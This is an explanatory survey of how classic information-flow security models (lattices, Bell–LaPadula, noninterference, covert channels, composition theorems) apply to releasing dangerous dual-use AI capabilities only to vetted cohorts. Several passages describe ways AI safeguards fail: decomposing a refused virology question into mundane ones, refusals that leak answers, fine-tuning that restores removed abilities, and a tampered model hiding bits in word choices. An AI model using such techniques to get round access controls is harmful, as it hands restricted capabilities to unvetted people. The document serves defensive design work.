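# Information-flow models for releasing dangerous AI capabilities to separate groups of users

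## What it means to unlock a capability for one group and not another

Large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants, usually serve all their users from a single copy, but those users should not all be able to do the same things with it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) points out that knowledge used to make vaccines overlaps with knowledge used to make biological weapons. Cybersecurity skills can likewise be used to defend computer systems or to break into them. Such abilities are called dual-use. A developer that gives every user the same access must either withhold these abilities from vaccine researchers or make them available to attackers.

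Developers often can't tell from a request alone whether they should answer it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunologist needs the answer, but so might someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. The two cases differ in who is asking and why, and anyone can lie about that in a chat window. So developers have begun to vet users. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) described the leading laboratories as converging on selective access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adjusts safeguards for approved security professionals, and OpenAI restricts GPT‑Rosalind to approved users in qualified organisations (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

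An information-flow policy is a rule about where information may end up. Computer scientists have well-developed mathematics for such rules. The nature of language models and exactly what the developer wants to withhold determine whether the developer can write a selective release as such a rule, and whether anyone can then check that a model satisfies it.

### What the users share

A language model predicts the next fragment of a text. Its weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, the developer runs it over an enormous body of text, called the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved its predictions. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions,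 or refuse some of them.

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) treats as standard an arrangement in which every customer uses the same base model weights, and refusals and filters control the output. A filter that blocks virology answers for the general public does not remove the virology knowledge from those weights.

The obvious solution is to train a separate model for each group on data that excludes the subjects forbidden to that group. Roland and colleagues call this a gold standard, but it is too expensive at the largest scale because each distinct set of abilities needs its own training run. Methods such as GRAM, which confines each subject to a removable part of one model, are meant to achieve the same result with a single run.

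Keeping a capability locked for one group depends largely on users never getting the model's weights. Someone who has them can fine-tune the model, and Roland and colleagues note that a few examples may quickly restore an ability that a developer tried to remove after training. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) therefore assumes query access, meaning that users can only send inputs and see outputs.

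### Two domains and four cohorts

A principal is the party a rule applies to. Lampson (2004), in *Computer Security in the Real World*, uses the word for the source of a request, which is usually a person but possibly a group, a machine or a program. For Vanagas and colleagues, it may be a user, an endpoint (an address where other software reaches the model) or an API key (a code that identifies that software). Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, assumes that each person has exactly one identity in the system, but adds that real systems often violate this assumption. A virologist with one account at work and another at home is two principals, and the home account counts as an ordinary member of the public.

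A cohort is a group of principals whom the developer vets and serves alike. A capability domain is a named area of dangerous ability that the developer can unlock or withhold, and a principal's capability profile is the set of domains that the developer has unlocked for it. Take a developer who recognises two domains, V for advanced virology and C for offensive cybersecurity, and who serves four cohorts:

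| Cohort | Capability profile |
|---|---|
| The public | ∅ (no domain) |
| A licensed biosecurity laboratory | {V} |
| A security firm | {C} |
| A government agency | {V, C} |

The profiles can be ordered by inclusion, so that one is below another when the other contains everything in it. The public's empty profile is at the bottom and the agency's is at the top. The laboratory's and the firm's are in between, with neither above the other, so the order forms a diamond. A single ranking of trust levels would be wrong here, because placing the firm above the laboratory would give the firm virology capabilities that nobody meant it to have.

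The diamond is a small example of a lattice: an ordered set in which any two elements have a meet and a join. The meet of two profiles (written ∧) is the largest profile contained in both, and the join (written ∨) is the smallest profile containing both. For sets of domains these are just intersection and union:

{V} ∧ {C} = ∅

{V} ∨ {C} = {V, C}

Vanagas and colleagues attach a situation to each operation. The meet describes one principal under two sets of restrictions. Suppose the laboratory and the firm share a consultant, and the developer applies both organisations' restrictions to the consultant's account. The laboratory's profile excludes C, the firm's excludes V, and the consultant gets what the public gets. (The developer might decide instead that two approvals add up. That would be a fresh grant of {V, C}, and somebody would have to justify it.)

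The join describes what principals have when they pool their access. A virologist at the laboratory might trade answers with a penetration tester at the firm, who is paid to break into systems to find their weak points. Together they would have access to both domains, which is the agency's profile, although the developer vetted neither of them for it.

The word "smallest" in the definition matters once there are more domains. If we add N for nuclear physics, {V, C, N} also contains both {V} and {C}, but the virologist's and the tester's answers don't give them N. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) states the requirement in two parts: A and B must both lie below A ∨ B, and if A and B both lie below some D, then A ∨ B must also lie below D.

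The lattice classifies information as well as people. Each answer carries a label listing the domains it draws on, and a principal may receive the answer only if their profile contains every domain on the label. Sandhu draws the same diamond for a personnel database, with salary and medical records in place of V and C. A memo that combines a virology answer with a hacking answer takes the join of their labels, so only the agency may read it. Denning shows that information may flow to several recipients exactly when it may flow to the meet of their classes, so a bulletin for both the laboratory and the firm can contain only public material.

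With n domains there are 2ⁿ possible profiles, so ten domains give 1,024. But Sandhu expects a real system with many categories to use only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

### Who may ask, and where the answer may go

Most security software works by access control. In Lampson's description, a guard identifies the principal making a request, looks up what that principal may do, and allows or refuses the request. In the information-flow model, the guard instead decides whether information may travel to a given principal.

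Access rules and information-flow policies give different results when a user forwards an answer. A member of the laboratory asks the model a virology question, and the guard finds V in the account's profile and releases the answer. The laboratory member then emails it to a friend at the security firm, whose profile is {C}. This breaks no access rule, because the laboratory member was entitled to ask and the friend asked the model nothing. It does violate an information-flow policy, because an answer with the label {V} has reached a principal without V. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) write in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access checks "place restrictions on the release of information but not its propagation".

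A user with access can leak information without acting in bad faith. In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick can copy the contents into a new file and let Harry read that. But Dick may also be loyal and simply use a text editor, supplied by Harry, that secretly makes the copy. The equivalent for the laboratory would be a note-taking program that saves every answer to a folder the security firm can open.

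Giving access only to users who will not pass answers on would be circular in the way Sabelfeld and Myers describe for programs. The programs that can safely have access are the ones that already obey the information-flow policy, and access control cannot identify them.

Information-flow control also has a gap, because it can't stop a laboratory member from emailing the model's output to someone outside the group. In the military-style model that Sandhu presents, the restrictions on writing apply to programs, while "human users are trusted not to leak information". Denning sets a higher standard, that a secure system should stop users from getting information indirectly by collaborating with others who are authorized to see it. A model provider can write that standard into a policy, but it can't control what the laboratory emails. It can extend the rule by contract, as Anthropic does for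 approved security firms that run a service for clients. The clients receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never the model's raw output. This information-flow rule depends on the firm keeping its word or fearing the loss of its access.

### Stating, enforcing, checking

Lampson divides the study of any secure system into three parts: what the system is supposed to do (policy), how it does it (mechanism), and whether it really works (assurance). Keeping these separate is useful because success with one is easy to mistake for success with another.

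In the running example, the policy is that no information whose label includes V may reach a principal whose profile lacks V. Lampson warns that an informal rule like this needs a great deal of elaboration before a computer can enforce it, because somebody has to describe precisely both the authorised people and the protected information. The people are easier to describe, since a developer can ask for licences and identity documents. The protected information is "advanced virology", and there is no agreed list of what that contains.

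A policy should also give the laboratory access to virology. Lampson observes that this requirement gets more attention in practice, because people complain immediately when they cannot do their work, while excessive access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. A virologist who is refused will promptly write to the developer, but a member of the public who receives an answer meant for the laboratory has no reason to report it.

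A developer might restrict a capability to one group by training a separate model, fine-tuning the model to refuse other users, filtering its answers, or building a switch into its weights. These methods fail in different ways. Wybitul notes that filters sometimes have to be less capable than the model they monitor so that they run fast enough, and that an attacker can exploit the difference. Training a separate model avoids this weakness but doesn't make the policy more precise. A developer who removes virology from the training data must still decide which papers count as virology.

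Assurance is hardest, for a reason Lampson gives about ordinary software. Programs with many satisfied users often contain thousands of bugs, because normal use reaches very few of a program's possible states, and attackers look for the others. A language model accepts any text, so a tester can try only some of the inputs the policy covers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, proposes having a team attack the safeguards with extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how they work, to make up for the greater effort a real adversary might spend. This falls well short of proving that no input succeeds, but according to the paper it measures how difficult it is to reach the dangerous capability. The paper adds that relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

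### Why a capability is harder to label than a document

An official can read an existing document, decide how sensitive it is and stamp it, and any copy can carry the same stamp. Very little of this carries over to a language model, whose knowledge of virology built up as training on papers, textbooks and other data adjusted its weights. Wybitul, drawing on earlier reviews of attempts to delete knowledge from finished models, reports that it is hard to tell where a capability begins and ends, to remove it without damaging something else, or to find the training examples that produced it.

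Developers therefore infer a model's capabilities from tests. Shah and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which developers assemble tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability and set a score above which misuse becomes a concern. "This model has V" then means that the model scored high enough on those tasks. A different set of tasks would give V a different boundary, and a low score may only show that the testers did not prompt the model in the right way.

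According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject across the whole network, so there is no single part to lock. Rauba and colleagues therefore propose defining a user's access privilege as the set of internal computations the model can carry out for that user's request, regardless of what it outputs. This definition gives developers something definite to control, but it doesn't specify which computations correspond to which subjects. Vanagas and colleagues, who build on the idea, explicitly say they don't claim to map privilege levels to capabilities.

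The deepest problem is entanglement, which means that general knowledge already contains part of the dangerous knowledge or leads to it. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Shah and colleagues suspect that removing a dangerous capability entirely may damage too many beneficial uses to be practical.

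Entanglement makes the labels themselves unreliable. Wybitul describes attackers who take a question that any safeguard would refuse, such as how to modify a virus so that it escapes immune detection, and break it into a series of mundane ones. Suppose the developer has labelled each of the mundane answers ∅. The join of any number of empty sets is empty, so the whole collection counts as public, even though the person holding it may have learnt a piece of V. The join is correct, so the error lies in the labels the developer gave to the individual answers.

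The developer could put the label {V} on the mundane answers from the start. Wybitul proposes something close to this, in which experts split a topic such as the handling of a dangerous pathogen into procurement, cultivation, purification and equipment, then judge how often each part serves harmless purposes. But Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge might break down entirely into parts that harmless work needs. The developer would then have to either withhold those parts from the biology student by labelling them {V}, or make them available to the attacker as well by labelling them ∅.

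## Clearances, compartments and the first limits, 1973 to 1985

Military and government sites once wanted people with different clearances to share one expensive computer, much as model providers now want different cohorts of users to share one language model. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* describes sites that bought separate computers for highly classified work, despite the cost, because they did not want to risk a leak. Training a separate model for each cohort is the same solution, and it is also expensive.

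In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) sought a shared computer whose security they could prove. They based their idea of security on how the government classifies documents. A document has a level, such as secret or top secret, and may also belong to compartments, which cover particular projects. To read it, a person must have a high enough clearance and a need to know for each of its compartments.

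### No reading up, no writing down

The Bell–LaPadula model has subjects, which are running programs that act for users, and objects, such as files. Each has a level and a set of compartments. A subject S may read an object O only if

level(S) ≥ level(O) and compartments(S) ⊇ compartments(O).

When both conditions hold, S's label dominates O's. This is the no-read-up rule. Sometimes neither label dominates the other, as with the laboratory's and the firm's profiles. Bellovin (2005) gives the example of a secret clearance for submarines and a top secret clearance for planes.

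Bell and LaPadula then prove their Basic Security Theorem. A state of the computer is secure if every file that a program has open satisfies the rule. If the computer starts in a secure state, the labels never change, and the computer checks the rule each time a program opens a file, then every later state is secure too. The proof is a short induction. At each step, the computer has checked any newly opened files, and the files that were already open still have the same labels. Bell and LaPadula wanted certainty, "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy".

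The read rule does not stop a program from copying what it reads. In the 1973 report's example, a program that may add text to a file with a low classification could add secret material, and someone with a low clearance could then open the file. The model therefore gained a no-write-down rule, also known as the star property. Bell (1988) states in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* that the label of anything a program has open for writing must dominate the label of anything else it has open for reading. A further rule requires every access to appear in a table of permissions called the access matrix.

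In the running example all four cohorts can have the same level, so only the compartments V and C matter. A program that the laboratory runs with the label {V} has these permissions:

| Label of the file | May the program read it? | May the program write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | Yes | No |
| {V} | Yes | Yes |
| {C} | No | No |
| {V, C} | No | Yes |

In the last row, the laboratory may add material to one of the agency's files even though it cannot read the file. This is allowed because the agency's clearance covers everything the laboratory knows.

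The laboratory member who forwards a virology answer to a friend at the security firm obeys the read rule, since the member's label {V} contains the answer's label {V}. The email breaks the write rule, because the mail program has an answer labeled {V} open and is trying to write it to a mailbox labeled {C}, which does not contain V. "Down" is slightly misleading here, since the firm is beside the laboratory in the lattice, not below it. The rule forbids the write because the destination's label does not dominate the source's.

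A computer that applied the labels would refuse to send that email, but the laboratory member could still read the answer on the screen and retype it on a phone. Bell and LaPadula aimed only to certify that no compromise occurs "within the digital computer". Metere's *enclawed* (2026) describes software that applies Bell–LaPadula labels to an AI assistant inside a single organisation, where somebody could still photograph the screen.

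### Labels that only rise

Bell and LaPadula put labels on files and programs, and Denning also put them on the results of calculations. The result of any calculation carries the join of its inputs' labels, like the memo that combines a virology answer with a hacking answer. Without this rule, the sum of two inputs, a + b, might be allowed to go somewhere that a could not, and a program could deliver a there by setting b to zero and sending the sum.

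The rule makes checking easier because a sequence of operations is secure if each operation in it is secure. But finding all the operations that move information is difficult. For example, a program might start with b at a nonzero value and then run the instruction "if a = 0, set b to 0". Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the computer skipped the assignment. Denning calls this an implicit flow.

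Refusals can also reveal information. Suppose a member of the public asks whether a certain mutation helps a virus evade antibodies. If a filter blocks the reply only when the true answer is yes, the refusal reveals the answer. Denning describes a similar trick, in which a program deliberately attempts forbidden operations and its owner reads the secret from the log of violations.

Implicit flows can defeat a system that updates labels as it goes along. Denning takes this example from earlier work by Fenton, with a as the secret and b and c both starting as false and public:

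```
if a is false, set c to true
if c is false, set b to true
```

Suppose the computer raises a variable's label only when it assigns something to that variable. If a is true, the first line changes nothing, so c stays false and public. The second line then sets b to true, and b stays public because the assignment depended only on c, which is public. If a is false, c becomes true and takes on a's label, so the second line does nothing and b stays false and public. Either way, b ends up equal to a, with a public label. Denning's solution is to analyse the program in advance and raise the label of every variable that a branch could change, whether or not the branch runs.

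This solution is safe because it counts every possible influence, and that is exactly what makes it useless for an ordinary language model. Every training document helps to adjust the weights, and the weights produce every answer. By Denning's rule:

label(weights) = label(document 1) ∨ … ∨ label(document n) = {V, C}

label(answer) = label(weights) ∨ label(prompt) = {V, C}

If a model's training data includes even one restricted virology paper and one restricted hacking manual, a pancake recipe from the model carries the label {V, C}, and only the government agency may read it. This is label creep, in which labels rise as information combines until almost everything is at the top. The design of some early systems encouraged it. Denning mentions ADEPT, in which a program's label was the join of the labels of all the files it had opened and could never fall.

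The policy against leaks still holds, since no virology reaches the public. But the laboratory cannot use the virology answers that the developer meant to give it, and the public has no model. One solution is to keep V material out of the weights that serve the public. The other is to lower the labels. An output filter does this whenever it treats a pancake recipe as public, although the recipe came from weights labelled {V, C}. Denning's rules do not justify that step, so the guarantee against leaks now depends on the filter's accuracy.

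### Obeying the rules by changing the labels

Lowering labels can make the Bell–LaPadula rules meaningless. In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) restates a result from a 1985 note: the Basic Security Theorem does not depend on a sensible definition of security. Even if a secure state is defined as one in which programs read up and write down freely, the same proof by induction works, so the theorem gives no reason to trust the definition.

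McLean's System Z satisfies the Bell–LaPadula definition of security at every moment, yet lets everyone read everything. It starts in a secure state and has only one operation. When a program requests any access to any file, the system lowers all programs and files to the lowest level, adds the permission to the access matrix and grants the request. Everything then has the same label, so nobody can read up or write down. McLean concluded that a definition of security must restrict how a system moves between states, as well as the states themselves.

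Bell replied that the model had never been presented as covering every intuition about security, and that a principle called tranquility rules out System Z. Strong tranquility means that the labels of objects never change after the start, while weak tranquility allows changes only when an authorized subject explicitly requests them. Bell also defended mass downgrading in some cases. For example, soldiers observing an enemy from a forward position might carry a computer that overwrites all its files if capture is imminent, then marks the blank files as unclassified. Such a computer needs a rule very like System Z's.

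Bell and McLean also disagreed about whether tranquility had always been part of the model. Bell cited the 1973 report, whose first theorem assumes fixed labels. McLean relied on the 1976 edition, which does not mention the principle and contains a rule that violates it. McLean has the better case, because the 1973 report also proves a revised theorem that lets classifications fall "without security compromise". Bell's restatement of System Z lowers the files' classifications and leaves users' clearances unchanged, so it meets that theorem's conditions.

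This limit does apply to a provider with a few fixed cohorts, because the labels can change even if the cohorts don't. Suppose biology students complain about refusals, and the provider responds by relabeling half of virology from {V} to ∅. The public can now get those answers, but the provider's records will still truthfully show that no answer labeled {V} has reached them. An auditor would also need a record of every change to the labels, who approved it and why.

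Weak tranquility is a reasonable rule for those changes, because strong tranquility would stop a developer from correcting a label after learning that a topic is more dangerous than it seemed. Neither version prevents mistakes by a filter that labels each new answer as the model produces it. If the filter labels a virology answer ∅, the label is wrong from the start, and both versions only restrict later changes.

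### Can a permission spread?

The access matrix raises a different question, because users can often pass on their permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object and a set of rights in each cell. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a list of basic operations. Each operation adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give a friend the right to read it.

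Harrison and colleagues call a starting matrix safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that did not already have it. They proved that no algorithm can decide this question for every system. Their proof builds a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, inside the access matrix:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
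2. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. One further right marks the position of the machine's head and the state the machine is in.
3. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old rights and enters the new ones. If the head moves past the last cell, the command creates another subject.

The right that stands for a Turing machine's final state appears in the access matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can decide whether an arbitrary access matrix is safe.

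The question is decidable if each command performs just one basic operation, but Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file usually takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner. The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, since only finitely many matrices are then possible. Answering it can still be very slow, because the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

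In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in its analysis of commands with a single operation, but the main theorem still holds. They also questioned the paper's formal definition of a leak, which says that a right leaks if it enters a matrix cell that lacked it immediately beforehand. Under that definition, taking away someone's permission and then restoring it counts as a leak. They preferred to compare each later matrix with the starting one.

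Undecidability mostly does not apply to a provider with fixed cohorts. Four cohorts and two domains give eight cells, and each cell either contains the right to use the domain or does not, so there are at most 2⁸ = 256 possible matrices. A computer could check them almost instantly. If only the provider can change a profile, there is even less to check, because no user has a command that grants rights.

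The problem could return if the laboratory's administrator could create accounts, those accounts could create API keys, and those keys could create further keys. But the provider writes the rules and can choose ones that are easy to analyse, such as a rule that a new key never has a domain its creator lacked. An induction like Bell and LaPadula's then shows that V can reach only the accounts the provider approved for V and the keys that descend from them.

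However, a safe matrix does not stop information from spreading. When the laboratory member emails an answer to the security firm, no one gains a new right. Metere rejects the access matrix as a basis for AI assistants because its safety problem is undecidable and because it does not enforce a lattice. The missing lattice is a much better reason for a provider with a handful of cohorts.

### Channels that nobody intended

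Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from opening any other files, but it might still pass the confidential data to the program's owner, and the customer would probably never find out. Lampson calls the task of preventing this leak the confinement problem.

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program might keep the data until its owner next calls it, save the data in the owner's folder or send a message. It could also hide information in the bill, because the program's owner has to see a copy. More subtly, it could vary how much it computes and how often it uses the disk, so that another program on the same computer can detect the changes in speed. Lampson calls this a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication. With a suitable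 code, any effect on performance, however small, can carry a message, although sending it may take a long time.

A program can leak information just by reading. Suppose the computer blocks a program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. A laboratory program with the label {V} opens a public file to signal a one and leaves it closed to signal a zero. A public program then tries to write to the same file and gets an error if the bit is one. With two more files to signal "sent" and "received", the programs can transmit a continuous stream. The no-read-up and no-write-down rules permit all of these accesses. Lampson classes the lock as storage, so a designer could label it too, but only after recognizing that it stores information. Denning explicitly excludes covert channels, such as system load, from the lattice model.

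Complete isolation would confine a program, but Lampson considers it impractical. He instead proposes masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the bill and the covert channels. For instance, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the computer could slow the program down or make pointless disk requests to hide its real activity. This can be expensive, so Lampson also suggests accepting some leakage and limiting how much information each covert channel can carry.

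The confinement problem applies fully to a model provider, even one with only four cohorts, because a covert channel needs only one sender, one receiver and something they share. If the laboratory and the public use the same servers, one group's activity may affect the other's response times. Lampson's point about memory also applies. If the provider trained the shared model on the laboratory's conversations, the model would have a memory of them, and the public might later retrieve some of that material.

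The timing channels are probably not the first concern, since a laboratory member who can send an email doesn't need to signal through response times. They matter more once the provider has closed the easier routes, for instance by running the laboratory's virology work in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to a shared service.

The model's answer is a bigger problem than the bill. Both are legitimate channels in Lampson's classification, but a bill in a fixed format might carry only a few bits or tens of bits, while an answer can run to hundreds of words. If a tampered-with model could choose between two equally good words in 50 places, those choices would carry 50 bits, enough to pick out one message from about 10¹⁵. Masking does not help here, because the customer would have to work out the answer in advance, as they can with a bill, and would then not need the model.

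Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Labels protect only the channels that somebody has thought to label. Noninterference, a later definition of security, instead compares everything an observer can see under different secrets.

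## Noninterference and why secure parts can make an insecure whole, 1982 to 2010

The Bell–LaPadula rules control which files a program may open, so they miss any channel that nobody thought to treat as a file. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) starts instead from what each user sees. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. A security policy is a list of such statements, and whoever writes it doesn't have to know all the channels in advance.

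### Deleting a user from the history

Goguen and Meseguer treat a system as a machine that is always in some state. Each command from a user can move it to a new state, and the state determines what each user sees. A history w is a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who gave it. To test whether a group G interferes with anyone, delete all of G's commands from w. Later authors call this operation the purge function. If out(w, u) is what user u sees after the history w, then G does not interfere with a second group when

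out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u)

for every history w and every user u in the second group.

Suppose the provider's service lets customers upload notes for the model to consult. Let G be the laboratory and let the second group be the public. Here is a history with three steps:

1. A member of the public asks how vaccines work.
2. The laboratory uploads an unpublished note that mutation M helps a virus evade antibodies.
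3. The member of the public asks whether mutation M matters.

Purging deletes step 2 and leaves the two public questions. If the service keeps each customer's notes separate, the last question gets the same reply in both histories. If it stores the notes in a memory that all customers share, the reply may change from "I don't know" to the correct answer, and the service fails. It also fails if a filter replaces the correct answer with a refusal, because the public would have seen "I don't know" if the laboratory had uploaded nothing.

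With more than two groups, the purge for a given observer deletes the commands of everyone whose profile is not contained in the observer's:

| Observer | Whose commands the purge deletes |
|---|---|
| The public, ∅ | Laboratory, firm, agency |
| The laboratory, {V} | Firm, agency |
| The security firm, {C} | Laboratory, agency |
| The agency, {V, C} | Nobody's |

Goguen and Meseguer's rules can also apply to particular commands. In one of their examples, commands that change permissions have no effect on anyone unless the security officer gives them. Under this rule, an attempt by the laboratory's account to unlock C for itself must not change what any user sees. Rules can also have conditions, so a provider that approves a laboratory halfway through a history could require that the laboratory's virology requests have no effect before approval, but allow them to have effects afterward.

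### What the definition catches

The file-lock trick from the confinement problem obeys every Bell–LaPadula rule but violates noninterference. This is because the error that carries the signal to the public program disappears when the purge deletes the laboratory program's commands.

Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* points out that noninterference is also more permissive in one respect. It would let a member of the public tell the service to copy a file from one of the laboratory's folders to another. That breaks the no-read-up rule, but the public learns nothing from it.

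The bigger gain is for programs that must handle everyone's information. *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of a file server, which must read and write files at every level. Bell and LaPadula exempted such trusted processes from the rules for ordinary programs, but had no standard rules for how they should behave. A language model that serves all four cohorts is in the same position. Noninterference can apply to it because the definition refers only to inputs and outputs.

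The designers decide what counts as output when they define the output function. If they leave out response times, a proof of noninterference does not cover timing channels. Goguen and Meseguer also do not try to describe what users learn outside the system, so their model still does not cover the laboratory member's email to a friend at the security firm.

### Systems that behave randomly

The 1982 definition works only for deterministic systems, in which the same history always produces the same output. Language models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random, so the same question can get two different replies even if nobody has interfered.

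Sutherland's nondeducibility, from 1986, allows for this. A system is secure if nothing the public might see in any run would let it rule out a possible sequence of restricted inputs. In the three-step history, any reply the public might receive must be possible whatever the laboratory uploaded, even if it uploaded nothing.

This relation is symmetric, because if a reply rules out an upload, the upload also rules out the reply. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, called it a theory of information sharing because it does not distinguish the laboratory's influence on the public from the public's influence on the laboratory.

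Nondeducibility is also weak because it depends only on what is possible, not on how likely it is. An example from Purdue University has two users with high clearances and one with a low clearance. One high user sends a message in zeros and ones, and the other supplies a stream of random bits. The low user receives a 0 wherever the two streams match and a 1 wherever they differ. Given the right random bits, any message could have produced what the low user receives, so the system is secure by Sutherland's definition. It remains secure by that definition even if 99% of the "random" bits are zeros, although the low user then receives 99% of the message correctly.

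Noninterference, by contrast, is too strict here. It rejects the system even when the random bits are fair coin flips and the low user learns nothing, because deleting the other two users' commands changes what the low user receives.

Nondeducibility's weakness makes it nearly useless for language models. These models typically assign at least a tiny probability to almost every next fragment of text, so almost any reply is possible whatever the laboratory uploaded. A service could therefore satisfy nondeducibility while repeating the laboratory's notes to the public nearly every time.

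### Two secure systems that leak together

Most large systems are built from parts, so engineers would like to prove the whole secure by proving each part secure. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that this inference can fail. Brackin and colleagues, who include McCullough and Sutherland, give an example with two systems, A and B. In the running example, A could be a virology model and B a search tool that works with it.

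Each system receives restricted messages and also sends some of its own at times outsiders can't predict. When it stops, it publicly announces whether the total number of restricted messages it has received and sent is odd or even. System A sets its own stopping time and sends a public stop signal. System B stops when it receives such a signal.

By itself, A satisfies nondeducibility. If it announces "odd", the public can't rule out any particular number of incoming messages, because A might have sent one more message or one fewer. The same is true of B.

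Now connect the two, so that A's messages and its stop signal go to B, and B's messages go to A. Suppose k restricted messages cross the connection, a messages reach A from outside and b messages reach B from outside. Each message that crosses counts in both totals, once as sent and once as received:

A's total = k + a

B's total = k + b

If three messages cross and none arrive from outside, both systems announce "odd". If one message then reaches A from outside, A announces "even" and B still announces "odd". The public then knows that somebody with restricted access sent at least one message. In general, the two announcements differ exactly when a + b is odd.

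Each system's unpredictable messages hid the number it received. The connection puts the same k in both totals, so comparing the totals cancels it out. Encrypting two messages with the same string of random bits fails for the same reason.

The leak is only one bit, but Brackin and colleagues warn that it is not difficult to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

### The price of security that composes

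The weak point is B. If A receives a restricted message, it can send another before it stops, which restores the original parity. B can't do this if "stop" arrives immediately after the restricted message, so that sequence affects B's announcement differently from "stop" alone.

McCullough's solution was a stronger property called restrictiveness. Call two states equivalent if they differ only in restricted information. A system is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

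- It accepts any input in any state.
- If two equivalent states receive inputs with the same public part, they lead to equivalent states.
- If one of two equivalent states can produce some output, the other can produce output with the same public part, and the resulting states are equivalent.

Under the second condition, a restricted message alone can't change the public part of the state. B's parity must belong to the public part, because it determines what B announces as soon as "stop" arrives. But every restricted message changes the parity, so B is not restrictive.

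*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents restrictiveness as a property that is preserved when systems are connected. The proof compares two equivalent states of the combined system. If the first system can produce an output in one of them, the third condition of restrictiveness guarantees a matching output in the other. If that output is an input to the second system, the second condition guarantees that the second system's states remain equivalent. The combined system is therefore restrictive.

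One drawback is that the definition requires a system to accept every input. This excludes a server that rejects requests when busy, because a sender learns something about the server's state from whether it accepts the request.

Restrictiveness also ignores probability. Gray (1991) describes a system that remembers the last restricted input, which is 0 or 1, and gives the public a 0 or 1 that matches it 95% of the time. The system satisfies restrictiveness because both outputs are always possible. If its errors are independent, a user who takes the majority of three outputs will infer the input correctly more than 99% of the time. Gray's stronger version also requires equivalent states to produce each public event with the same probability, but it rejects some systems that have no such leak, and Gray proved only a limited composition result for it.

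McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared several properties by taking runs of a system, recombining their parts and asking whether the result is also a possible run. In a cascade, one system's output feeds the next. With feedback, the second system's output also returns to the first. The table shows whether each property survives when both systems have it:

| Property | What must also be a possible run | Survives a cascade? | Survives feedback? |
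|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | The restricted events of any run with the public events of any other | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Any run with its restricted events deleted | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninterference | The restricted inputs of any run with the public events of any other, plus some suitable restricted outputs | Yes | Not in general |

Noninference is easy to state but too weak. It guarantees that whatever the public sees is consistent with the restricted users having done nothing, but the public may still be able to rule out particular things those users might have done.

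Separability is much stronger, and McLean considered it close to ideal for systems that behave unpredictably. But it also prevents public activity from affecting restricted activity. The provider's service could not log the public's requests and send the log to the government agency, although McLean would let the agency read the public's inputs and outputs directly.

McLean advised avoiding feedback whenever possible. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when components are connected without feedback, and gave a method for connecting them with feedback that also preserves it. A provider that passes each prompt through a filter, then the model, then another filter has built a cascade, which has no feedback. AI agents are the harder case, because a model that calls a search tool, reads the results and searches again is in a feedback loop.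 Vanagas and colleagues acknowledge that their lattice of capability profiles also inherits the composition problem.

### Why one run is not enough

An auditor can't tell from a complete log of one day's traffic whether the service satisfies noninterference. The log might show that a member of the public asked about mutation M and received "I don't know", but noninterference depends on what the reply would have been if the laboratory had acted differently.

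McLean proves that no test of individual runs can solve this. If a system can do anything at all, any public output can accompany any restricted input, so the public learns nothing from the outputs. Keeping only the runs in which the system copies the restricted input to the public output gives a second system, which leaks. But every run of the second system is also a run of the first, so a test that judges runs one at a time and passes the first system must also pass the second.

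Programmers also remove possible runs when they settle choices that a specification leaves open, so a faithful implementation of a secure design can be insecure. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* states more generally that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours".

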